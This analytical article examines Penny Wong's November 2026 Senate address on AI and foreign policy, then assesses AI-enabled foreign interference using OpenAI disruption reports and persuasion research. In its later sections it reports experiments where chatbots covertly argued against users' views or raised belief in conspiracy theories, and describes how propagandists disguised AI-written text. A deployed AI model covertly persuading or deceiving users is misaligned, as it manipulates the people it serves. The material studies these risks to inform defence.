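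In the same week, ASEAN's leaders and Japan issued a joint statement on economic resilience that, according to the Lowy Institute, called for international AI arrangements to preserve countries' choice of technology suppliers. For many ASEAN members, that means being able to buy from both China and America. Japan also belongs to the Quad and Pax Silica, but it could support the statement because even a country that uses mostly American AI benefits from having alternative suppliers.

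The Philippine refusal had an immediate effect because the United States cannot build on the site without Manila's consent, but it changed nothing for other countries. The ASEAN-Japan joint statement covers a market of several hundred million people but creates no new supplier, and a government that wants a choice still has to find the money and the chips. Australia did not take part in that statement, but it already has the power that Marcos used, through its foreign investment and planning approvals.

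Australia did reach a similar agreement with one ASEAN member. On 24 November, the day of Penny Wong's address, Albanese and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed a joint statement in Canberra on developing AI and shaping the rules for it. Albanese said the two countries would work on regional and global approaches while keeping the technology "under human control", according to Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026). They also extended an agreement on keeping fuel moving during a crisis to cover food and medicine, but not chips or access to AI models.

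## What Wong told the Senate on 24 November 2026 and how it was received

Wong delivered her address, *Securing Australia's future in a changing world: Australian foreign policy for a new era*, to the Senate on the day that Albanese and Singapore's prime minister signed their statement on AI. Some journalists reported it as a speech about AI, and others as a defence of the American alliance, which she discussed at more length than AI. On AI, she mostly described the danger and repeated other ministers' announcements, but she also set Australia the goal of helping to shape how the world handles the technology.

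### Excerpts and headlines

Wong's office released excerpts in advance, according to The News International's *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge to gobal democracy* (2026). Ministers' offices often do this before an important speech. It brings a day of coverage before the speech as well as a day after, and until the full text is released, journalists can quote only the passages the office has chosen.

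Reuters focused its story of 23 November on the passages about AI. AAP's *Australia urged not to abandon US in changing order* (2026), published the next morning, focused on those about the United States and did not mention AI. Coverage of the delivered speech was divided in the same way. A live blog of the day in parliament, *Wong pleads for Australians not to abandon the US* (Remeikis, 2026), put the alliance in its headline, while Information Age, which technology workers read, led with AI and foreign interference.

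Reuters itself described AI as a "key challenge". Wong did not use the phrase in any passage that Reuters quoted, and the story listed AI alongside five other forces. The headline was fair in that AI had joined a short list of things that Australia thinks are changing the world, but AI had not become the main concern of Australian foreign policy.

Wong changed the AI passages very little when she spoke. The excerpt on Australia's record in setting rules ended "With artificial intelligence, we intend to do it again", and in the Senate she added "and" before that sentence.

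### The six shifts

Wong told senators she understood why Australians felt "anxious about the turmoil in the world", a line that the freelance journalist Hurst (2026) quoted in *Too big to fail*. The American war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, so the turmoil had reached people with no interest in foreign policy. She described six shifts in the international system:

1. States are threatening or using force and coercion more often.
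2. The United States and China have changed what they want and how they pursue it.
3. Power is spreading to middle powers.
4. Governments are using economic ties as levers against one another.
5. Technology, above all AI, is changing what makes a country powerful.
6. Countries are finding it harder to act together.

Wong used some of her strongest language about the great powers. She said the United States and China were competing "across every domain" and paying less attention to the guardrails that had once kept their rivalry from turning into conflict. She said China wanted to reshape the international order to suit its interests, and she quoted the line in the US national security strategy that America will no longer "prop up the entire world like Atlas".

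AI is part of that competition, and each country has reason to fear that the other will use any pause to get ahead. A common rule on testing would therefore have to work despite the distrust Wong described.

AI also complicates her point about middle powers. Indonesia may have more weight in a trade negotiation than it had twenty years ago, but it cannot train a frontier model. The News International noted that the race to build such models is concentrated in a handful of companies and nations. If AI becomes a main source of national power, middle powers could lose some of the influence they have gained from economic growth.

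AI's link with economic pressure is more direct. Wong said that trade settings, investment flows, shipping lanes, food security, undersea cables and critical minerals were "all being weaponised" and, in the same sentence, that cyberattacks had become more frequent and dangerous. Undersea cables carry nearly all of Australia's internet traffic with other countries, including Australians' questions to AI models in American data centres. A ship that damages a cable can slow or cut off that traffic.

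Wong said that global and regional institutions were not "working as they should" and that great-power rivalry too often paralysed their decisions. She argued against giving up on them, because middle powers that walked away would leave a vacuum, and "vacuums are rarely filled by peace". She called for reforming bodies like the United Nations and for middle powers to do more diplomacy together.

This diagnosis makes her aim for AI look harder to reach. Great powers that accept fewer limits on how they use their armies and markets are unlikely to welcome limits on a technology that strengthens both. An Australian foreign minister cannot change that alone, so the plan depends on smaller countries agreeing on something useful and then making it awkward or disadvantageous for the larger ones to stay out.

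### What she said about AI

Each of Wong's passages on AI describes the world, what the government was already doing, or what she would like to happen.

| What Wong said | Kind of statement | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| AI is reordering lives, economies and militaries | Diagnosis | Her Manila speech in July made a similar point |
| AI makes foreign interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise | Diagnosis | Albanese and ASIO had given similar warnings |
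| Australia is strengthening its critical technology, infrastructure and cyber resilience | Existing policy | Several departments were working on this |
| Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia will have mandatory duties | Existing policy | Albanese had announced the duties on 10 November |
| Investment is welcome on terms that work for all Australians | Existing policy | Albanese had set out terms for data centres in July |
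| Australia is working with partners on AI safety | Existing policy | Australia belonged to a network of testing bodies and had an agreement with Britain |
| The race to build frontier AI should not reward speed over prudence | Aspiration | No international rule |
| Countries should build trust and cooperate when things go wrong | Aspiration | Some sharing of information between partners |
| Australia intends to help shape the international order on AI | Aspiration | Albanese had called for global guardrails in September |

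In these passages Wong made no new commitment that an outsider could later check. She offered no money, proposed no treaty and created no new body. Her statement of intent about the international order comes closest, because the government has told parliament what it wants to achieve, and senators can ask her in a year which meetings she has called and which governments have agreed to anything.

Wong said AI and other new technologies were "spreading and disrupting faster than any previous revolutionary technologies". The claim about spread is easier to support than the claim about disruption. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release, whereas electricity took decades to reach most homes in rich countries. AI had the advantage that people already owned phones and computers to use it on. Disruption usually comes later than adoption and is harder to measure.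 For example, factory owners had electric motors for many years before they rearranged their buildings to get the full benefit.

Wong also said that nobody could fully foresee how AI would reorder lives, economies and militaries. If she is right, an international agreement that lists specific dangers will soon be out of date. Governments would do better to agree on how they will learn about a new danger and whom they will tell.

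On foreign interference, Wong cited recent disinformation operations, probably the Facebook pages that impersonated Australian politicians. Parliament's committee on AI was more specific the same day. Remeikis reported that it recommended action against political deepfakes and protection for people's likenesses. Those recommendations address the problem of a fake video of a senator more directly than anything Wong proposed. The government also reached the deal it needed that day on its planned digital duty of care for online companies.

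Wong's text said Australia was "legislating" mandatory safety and security protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country, but parliament had not yet seen a bill. The present tense made the policy sound further advanced than it was. That may have mattered to a foreign audience, because a minister who asks other governments to regulate AI has a better case if her own country is already doing it.

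Alongside the duties, she welcomed investment in frontier AI on "terms that work for all Australians". With that phrase she reassured voters that companies would not get whatever they asked for, and told companies that Australia still wanted their money. Australia can set its own terms, but it cannot stop Washington from adding others, as Trump had shown four days before the speech when he threatened his tax on data centres abroad.

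### Speed, prudence and cooperation when things go wrong

Wong said Australia would work with partners so that the race to develop frontier AI does not reward "speed over prudence". The reasoning behind that phrase is familiar in debates about AI. Suppose one company spends three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour while a rival releases a similar model immediately. The rival gets the customers, and the income to train its next model. The careful company then has a reason to test for only one month next time, even if all its staff would prefer three. Governments can face the same pressure when they think a rival's army will benefit from a faster AI programme.

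Appeals to conscience do little about this, because the careful company still loses customers. A rule that applies to all competitors works better, since nobody gains by skipping the tests. Australia can make such a rule for companies that operate there, and its planned law attempts to do so. But the country accounts for less than 2 per cent of the world economy, so a company could release a model there a few months late and race ahead everywhere else. Wong's aim therefore depends on similar rules in much larger markets, especially the United States.

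Xinhua quoted Wong's explanation that working with partners would mean "building trust between countries, cooperating when things go wrong" and a global response that matched the power of the technology. The last of these is too vague to act on. The United States and China do not trust each other, and Wong did not explain how Australia would build that trust.

The most practical idea in the address is cooperation when things go wrong. After the Medicare portal breach, Australia depended on OpenAI for a warning, and governments had no arrangement for passing one on. A minimal agreement would need an office in each country that can receive a warning at any hour, a shared idea of which incidents are serious enough to report, and a deadline for reporting them.

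Public health already works this way. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government that assesses an outbreak as a possible international emergency must report it within 24 hours, and each member country keeps a contact point open at all times. Governments have sometimes reported late because news of an outbreak can hurt a country's tourism and trade. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, with the added difficulty that a company usually knows about an incident before any government does. But a small group of countries, such as Australia, Britain, Japan and Singapore, could begin sharing warnings next year without a treaty.

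Such an arrangement would help less between the United States and China, where mistakes could be most dangerous, because each would worry that reporting a failure might reveal what its systems can do. That is a reason to begin with incidents affecting civilian websites and companies, which governments can discuss without giving away military secrets.

### How much of the speech was about AI

Wong spoke for 35 minutes. The AI passages that Reuters, Xinhua and Information Age quoted total roughly 200 words, which would take less than two minutes to read aloud. Even if she said twice as much about AI as they quoted, it would have taken up less than a tenth of the speech.

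Wong's passage on AI was short, but it may still matter because AI had been missing from her long list of dangers in the Hawke Lecture two years earlier. The framework for the government's response, however, was a year old. Wong again organised it around region, relationships, rules and resilience, which the Lowy Institute described as the four pillars of the speech, and she did not add AI as a fifth. The new duties for AI companies fit easily under resilience. According to an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the foreign affairs department had used that idea throughout a policy document in February 2025 and had applied it to cyber security, climate and the economy.

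Wong listed the region first. She described a strategy centred on Southeast Asia and the Pacific, with investment in development and in the connections between countries. Cedar News' *Amid changing threats, Australia should be a world leader on AI* (2026) quoted her as wanting "a region in balance, where sovereignty is respected". In Australian diplomacy, "balance" is a careful way of saying that no single country should be able to dictate to the others, and everyone in the region understands that Canberra has China in mind.

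Her balance also depends on American power, which is why the alliance took up so much of the speech even though it was not one of the four pillars. The Lowy Institute observed that when Wong turned to relationships she talked mostly about the United States, and that she twice called it "indispensable".

### The case for staying with America

Wong accepted that American policy had become uncertain. She said the United States was changing its priorities, where it used its resources and "what it expects of partners". Some people, she said, had concluded that Australia should abandon America, and presented a retreat from the alliance as "a road to autonomy". She thought retreat would instead leave Australia with fewer choices, because the country would surrender a main source of its strategic weight just when it needed influence, and would be less able to help maintain a regional balance that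 protects its own sovereignty.

She also suggested that America might change course. The midterm elections had just gone badly for Trump's party, and AAP described the result as a repudiation of his foreign policy, including the war with Iran. Wong concluded that the United States was a vigorous democracy, able "to remake and re-imagine itself", and that Americans were still contesting its foreign policy.

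The election is weak evidence for that hope. Voters showed they could punish a president's party, but Congress has limited control over foreign policy and Trump is due to stay in office until January 2029. Americans who dislike a war in Iran may not want to spend more on defending Asia either. Wong claimed only that the country can change, which is hard to dispute, but Australian policy depends on it changing in a particular direction.

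That was the main complaint in the Lowy Institute's commentary of 2 December, which summed up the government's policy as keeping its neighbours close without seriously offending Trump or Xi Jinping. Wong had spoken of a "new foreign policy" that Labor had "remade". The commentary partly agreed, citing calmer relations with China, a revived treaty with Indonesia, closer security ties with Japan and a string of agreements in the Pacific and Southeast Asia. The government had also just struck a deal with Solomon Islands. But on the United States, the commentary said the government still assumed that its ally would carry the load. Wong's optimism depended on a future president wanting to restore America's role in Asia and the country still having the means to do so.

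The text of the address partly supports the criticism. Wong did say that America was changing its priorities, and she put partners in the region at the centre of her plans. But she did not explain how Australia would defend itself if those partners proved too weak and American policy did not recover. A foreign minister has good reasons to leave that out of a public speech, since describing life without an ally can encourage the ally to leave, but the omission still leaves a gap that more partners alone do not fill.

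The commentary also accused Wong of arguing against a position that almost no one holds, because most Australians who want more autonomy want it within the alliance. This is largely fair, although Malcolm Fraser, a former conservative prime minister, argued in 2014 that Australia should end its strategic dependence on the United States, and he was not alone. Wong still chose the easier argument, because showing that abandoning America would be dangerous is simpler than answering someone who wants to keep the treaty but refuse some American requests.

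### Bases and submarines

It is harder to say what Australia could refuse to do in a war. This government has been preparing an air base at Tindal, in the Northern Territory, for American B-52 bombers, and a naval base at Stirling, in Western Australia, for nuclear-powered submarines. Officials describe these arrangements as deterrence. The Lowy Institute's commentary called them a contribution to American warfighting in Asia and said that defence officials privately admit the arrangements make it harder for Australia to stay out of a conflict with China.

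If American bombers flew from Tindal during a war over Taiwan, China would have a reason to attack the base. If Canberra refused to let them fly, it would break with its main ally in the middle of a crisis. Australian governments have long replied that American forces operate from their territory only with Australia's full knowledge and concurrence. That principle gives Australia a legal right to refuse, but it leaves unclear how a government would use that right under pressure. According to the commentary, no minister has explained how Australia will preserve its sovereignty as the American presence grows, and Wong did not do so in the address.

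The submarines raise the same worry. Shortly before the address, the AUKUS Public Inquiry, led by the former Labor minister Peter Garrett, reported that the agreement made Australia more likely to become involved in a war with China. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS inquiry scepticism runs only one way* objected that the inquiry doubted Washington's motives at length but barely questioned Beijing's. The objection matters because the risk of war also depends on what China does. Submarines that discourage an attack could reduce that risk, even if they would also draw Australia into any war that did begin.

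Wong gave her most direct reply outside the Senate, when she asked the Nine newspapers how Australia could contribute to the strategic balance in Asia "absent any long-range submarine capability". The Lowy Institute's commentary attributed the remark to frustration with the inquiry and noted that it was far more definite than anything in the address. Her question is a good reply to those who want no new submarines, but a weaker one to those who would buy conventional submarines or who doubt that American shipyards can build enough nuclear-powered boats to spare any for Australia in the 2030s. It does not address the inquiry's concern about being drawn into a war.

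The dispute has some bearing on AI because AUKUS covers not only submarines but also a programme for the three countries to develop advanced military technology together, including AI. Australia may be building military AI with the United States while asking the world to slow the race. The two aims can coexist, as countries often negotiate limits on weapons they possess, but other governments will notice the tension between them.

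### Rules and the International Criminal Court

Hurst, writing on 28 November, concentrated on another part of the speech, in which Wong said that countries large and small must "operate by the same rules" and that international law needed defending. A couple of weeks earlier, Rubio, the American secretary of state, had warned the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, against prosecuting Americans. He quoted the Roman general Pompey: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords."

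The Trump administration has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court to cripple its ability to operate, and Rubio has told allies that belong to the court to rein it in. Australia is a member and has declared "unwavering support" for the court's independence. A few days before the address, Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin, for whom the court has issued an arrest warrant over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. The three agreed that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction.

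In the Senate, Wong referred only to "political strain" on international institutions and to America's changing expectations of its partners. Hurst found this evasive, and compared it with an internet joke about a man who joins the search for a culprit when he is plainly the culprit. The criticism has some force, because a defence of rules is weaker when the speaker will not name the most powerful government attacking them, particularly when she was willing to say in the same speech that China wants to reshape the international order. Wong presumably judged that naming the United States would harm Australia more than it would help the court. She may have been right, but other countries will wonder whether Australia would be any franker about an American AI company.

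After an earlier round of American sanctions, Microsoft cut off the court's prosecutor from his emails. His office depended on an American supplier that had to consider American law. An Australian agency that ran its services on an American AI model would face the same risk, although the United States has shown no sign of wanting to do this to Australia. Wong did not say so, but her list of things that governments can turn into weapons also applies to allies' technology.

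However, the court is a particularly hard test of Washington's attitude to rules, because it can try soldiers and political leaders. An agreement to warn one another about runaway AI agents would require much less of the United States, which also has its own reasons to want one after the break-in at Hugging Face and the stray visa applications on a State Department website. Trump's hostility to the court therefore does not prove that he would reject all cooperation on AI, although it suggests that any agreement would have to be voluntary or clearly in America's interest.

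### Can Australia do what Wong promised?

In the Information Age report, Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society doubted that Australia had the skills for the job. He agreed with Wong that AI was a security issue but warned that "you can't shape a technology you can't operate". Ten days earlier, a single fault at Microsoft had disrupted the federal police, ASIO, Australia Post and health services. The hardware chain Bunnings was about to send two-fifths of its technology jobs overseas, and the airline Qantas was cutting 850 corporate jobs through outsourcing.

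Ralston's society has an interest in keeping such jobs in Australia, and his examples concern ordinary computing more than AI. Countries regularly regulate things they do not make. Australia can approve foreign medicines and airliners because it employs people who can read a clinical trial or inspect an aircraft. The equivalent for AI would be a few dozen specialists who can test a frontier model. The government should worry about how many of them it has, which is a separate matter from the jobs at Bunnings.

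A broader criticism is that Australia does not do what it asks of others. *Australia's foreign policy rhetoric clashes with reality*, by the political scientist Mark Beeson in Independent Australia, argues that the country's fossil fuel exports and unwavering allegiance to the United States undermine its ambitions as a middle power. Australia has asked other countries to cut emissions while selling them coal and gas, as its Pacific neighbours have often pointed out. On AI, it now asks for prudence while competing for some of the world's largest data centres. That is easier to defend, since a country can host a data centre and still require the models inside it to pass tests, but the defence depends on parliament passing the law.

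The form of the statement drew more praise. The Lowy Institute argued on 26 November that an annual or more frequent speech in parliament was easier to understand than a White Paper and showed the country's democratic foundations. Regular speeches would be particularly useful for AI, because a minister who had to return to the Senate each November would need to report progress or explain why there was none.

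### How Beijing's news agency covered it

Xinhua covered the address the same day in a short, neutral report. It concentrated on AI, quoting Wong on the race for frontier models, trust between countries and investment, and left out her remarks on foreign interference and China's aims. China also presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation on AI, so its official media could repeat the AI passages without embarrassment, though a news report is not a diplomatic reply.

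Australia may soon learn whether Beijing is willing to cooperate in practice. After the APEC summit of Pacific leaders, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *防境外勢力干預民主 澳洲將AI列為國安重大挑戰* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. Officials could use it to exchange contacts for emergencies or to discuss what counts as a serious incident, neither of which requires much trust. Foreign interference would be a much harder subject. Australia would be discussing AI safety with a government whose agencies it suspects of using the same technology against Australians, and it would have to decide how much of its knowledge about dangerous models it could safely share.

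## Whether AI makes foreign interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise

People running an online influence operation have to choose an audience, write and translate material, manage the accounts that publish it and adjust when something fails. AI shortens some of these tasks far more than others. Wong's claim that AI makes foreign interference faster and cheaper therefore applies more to some parts of an operation than to the whole, and it does not address whether the interference works.

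### Writing, translating and running the accounts

AI has changed writing the most. DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, began using AI in 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the change. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output without becoming less persuasive, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The owners may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

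Social media posts take even less effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of the company's reports on accounts it has banned, describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

AI translation is almost free, and it also hides where a text comes from. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written their English posts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). They had been less careful with the institute's website, where an article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", leaving in the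 Russian word for traffic light, which a good AI translator would have translated.

AI makes it easier to tailor messages to particular voters, but tailored messages may not be much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that messages customised for each reader persuaded people much better than one generic message.

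Running fake accounts still takes a lot of people. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI concluded from the reports that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, even though the operation also ran AI models on its own computers. Another network, which defended a Russian spiritual leader facing a court case in Argentina, had someone in Pakistan instructed to post 20 times a day from each fake account.

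Criminals have automated more of this work. A romance scam run from Cambodia used an AI chatbot to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, then passed the victims to human staff, who also used ChatGPT. A propagandist could copy this method, and AI agents that can use a browser should make that easier, though platforms would still be looking for the fake accounts.

Operators also use AI for office work. In a Russian operation in Latin America, they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This saves time, but the reports help the operation adjust only if they are accurate, and people whose jobs depend on a campaign have reason to exaggerate its success.

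### The price of a post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when AI saves a propagandist money. The model has five variables:

- w, the hourly wage of a human writer;
- L, the number of posts the writer produces in an hour;
- α, how many times faster a person can obtain and check an AI draft than write a post;
- c, the price of generating one draft;
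- p, the share of drafts good enough to use.

A post written by a person costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts written per hour. Musser used press reports on Russian "troll farms" to put wages at 1.41 to 9.53 US dollars an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of about 44 cents a post. With AI, a person spends less time on each draft but has to throw some away, so a usable post costs (w/(αL) + c)/p, where α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, c is the cost of generating a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable.

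Suppose that a person can check a draft five times faster than they can write a post, that generating a draft costs one cent, and that three drafts in four are usable. Each draft then costs 8.8 cents in labour and one cent in computing. Including the cost of unusable drafts, that comes to about 13 cents a post, compared with 44 cents for a post written by a person. Over ten million posts, the operator saves about 3.1 million dollars. Musser, who averaged over thousands of possible values, also found a saving of more than 3 million dollars when three-quarters of the drafts are usable, and found that AI began to save money once about a quarter were usable.

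Prices have fallen a long way since then. In 2023 OpenAI charged 60 dollars for a million tokens (pieces of words) from GPT-4, its best model at the time. In July 2024 it released a small model, GPT-4o mini, that cost 60 cents for the same amount. But even if the drafts had been free, the cost in the example would have fallen only from 13 cents to just under 12, because most of the money pays the person who checks them.

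The bigger change is that models have become good enough for some operators to stop checking their output. Without checking, ten million short posts would have cost about $24,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price and $240 at the later price, compared with $4.4 million for human writers.

Those figures cover only the text. Musser noted that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to 600,000 dollars a year. One proposal, for what appeared to be an election interference team, included a network of local agents and large public events, and cheap text does little to reduce the cost of either.

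A few million dollars is not much to a government that wants to influence another country's politics, but it matters far more to a small business, such as those in Sri Lanka and Vietnam that run fake Australian pages for advertising money. Cheap AI may therefore do more to increase the number of people who can afford to deceive foreigners than to help states that already do so.

### Whether people can recognise it

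Operators try to hide their use of AI. A user writing about African politics asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid long dashes, which many readers now associate with chatbots. Someone once deleted the dashes from a finished article and left garbled sentences, but a news site in Ghana still published it. Many of the user's articles appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists.

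An Iranian operation had similar success with editors. It invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare the pitches. The editors' main mistake was to trust an author they had not checked, and a fluent human writer could have fooled them in the same way. AI helped by producing fluent English for people who might not have been able to write it themselves.

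Software does not reliably detect AI text. In 2024 Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI, which sells tools against disinformation, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that no reliable detector existed and probably none ever would. He cited students punished over false results. False alarms matter even more on a social network, because nearly all the posts are genuine. A detector that wrongly flagged one human post in a hundred would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every million posts it checked.

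Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would not identify foreign interference, because many Australians use AI to write their own posts. The visual faults that exposed the AI-generated protesters on the page Inside Australia become rarer as the tools improve, and a video without them could still have been made by an Australian.

Knowing that a speaker is an AI also gives people limited protection. In experiments reported in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), chatbots changed participants' minds even though the researchers had told all of them that they were talking to an AI. Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them helps more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested arguments on 60 British policy questions, and its main finding was that disclosing this intent reduces persuasion. A covert operation depends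 on hiding its purpose, which a "made with AI" label would not reveal.

An influence operation is hardest to recognise when its subject is a real local concern. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans hold this view without prompting from China, and Australians are having the same argument. A government that tried to identify interference by its subject matter would also suspect citizens who were expressing their own views.

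### Finding out who is responsible

Detection means noticing that a post is fake or that a group of accounts is working together, which is enough for a platform that only wants to remove a page. A government needs attribution, which means establishing who runs the accounts and for whom, before it can expel a diplomat, impose sanctions or prosecute anyone for foreign interference.

The Australian Federal Police expect attribution to become harder. In an October submission to the parliamentary committee on AI, Deputy Commissioner Ian McCartney wrote that wider access to AI tools was likely to blur "the distinction between state-sponsored activity, criminal offending, and broader influence activities". Information Age reported that he also expected police use of AI to raise questions about the reliability of evidence, and that he said agencies would need to get better at identifying and attributing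 malicious activity.

The distinction between covert influence and ordinary marketing was already blurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a Russian operation called Stop News that also produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling, which suggested that a company was selling both services. If the same employee uses the same tools to write a gambling advertisement and a false story about a politician, investigators cannot tell from the posts who ordered the story, and need payment records, messages or a witness.

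AI has also made interference easier to recognise in one respect, though only for the company that runs the model. An operator who uses ChatGPT reveals to OpenAI the language of their prompts, their working hours and often their manager's instructions. The Burke Institute investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the whole false institution, which might otherwise have lasted longer.

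Operators can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The Chinese user's reports mentioned local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about the wider campaign only because the user asked for help with those reports. The posts it later found online did not seem to come from its models.

### AI against champion debaters

In experiments, AI has become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Skilled persuaders earned bonuses for success, and the debaters could choose the topics.

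| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers. In a separate study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

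Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. It replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write shorter messages, it only tied with the coached debaters.

An account posing as a retired nurse in Geelong would arouse suspicion if it produced 300 well-informed words in a second, so a covert interference operation would have to give up some of AI's advantage to stay hidden. It would still have the equivalent of a champion debater for every conversation, and no troll farm could hire that many skilled people.

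AI can be persuasive even when the facts do not support its argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

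### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A later experiment came closer to real life and found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
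- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

The open conversation put the argument in front of everyone in the group. The covert chatbot could make its argument only when a user brought up economic policy, and people who ask a chatbot for recipes or help with a spreadsheet may go weeks without doing so. If a message moves those who hear it by 21 points but only one person in a hundred hears it, average opinion moves by about a fifth of a point. The gap therefore does not mean that people resist hidden arguments better than open ones.

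Political scientists distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that comparisons between chatbots and ordinary campaigning must account for both. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to take part. David Rand, who helped run the studies in the AIhub report, said that getting people to engage with a bot at all is "a high bar".

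In a real campaign, unlike in an experiment, opponents also answer back, friends disagree, and months may pass between a message and a vote. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguished persuasion, which offers reasons that people can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The debating experiments mostly tested reasoned argument, whereas the fake Australian news pages offer short lies about politicians and very little argument, so a large effect in one does not tell us much about the other.

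The eight-week study covered only one economic policy, and people may be easier to persuade on a subject they know less about. Its design is also closer to a hostile government controlling a popular chatbot than to an anonymous Facebook page. A shift of 1 point across millions of users could matter in a close election, but the government would have to hide the manipulation from everyone who tests the chatbot.

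### How far real operations have reached

AI companies' reports mostly describe small audiences. The Rybar tweets come close to a natural experiment, because one prompt produced them all. The most popular got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57, from an account with 827. The accounts' existing audiences seem to have mattered far more than who or what wrote the tweets.

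OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy response or call for violence. It put the Burke Institute near the bottom of category 3 because its posts typically got few views. The fake Dr Godsin reached the low end of category 4, which covers spread into mainstream media, even though his promoters' largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

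The Latin American operation was the first that OpenAI had rated as high as category 5. It worked through a fake research centre whose local employees wrote much of its published material, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips. Fact-checkers and officials had to rebut some of the false claims. OpenAI said this operation and the Iranian one "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

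People have long argued that distribution matters more than production. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that propagandists struggle if they cannot put their content in front of people in a credible way. The cases since then support him. The successful operators used the audience or reputation of a popular account, a newspaper or honest researchers, and AI cannot yet produce an audience or a reputation on demand.

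OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, because it makes the company's product look less dangerous. It also sees only the operators who use its models and get caught, and they may be the careless ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that if superhuman persuasion worked outside the laboratory, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. That argument is reasonable for large effects, but a covert operation that moved a few thousand votes might leave no visible result. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, is more cautious. It notes that the reported cases illustrate the risk but don't show how effective the influence is.

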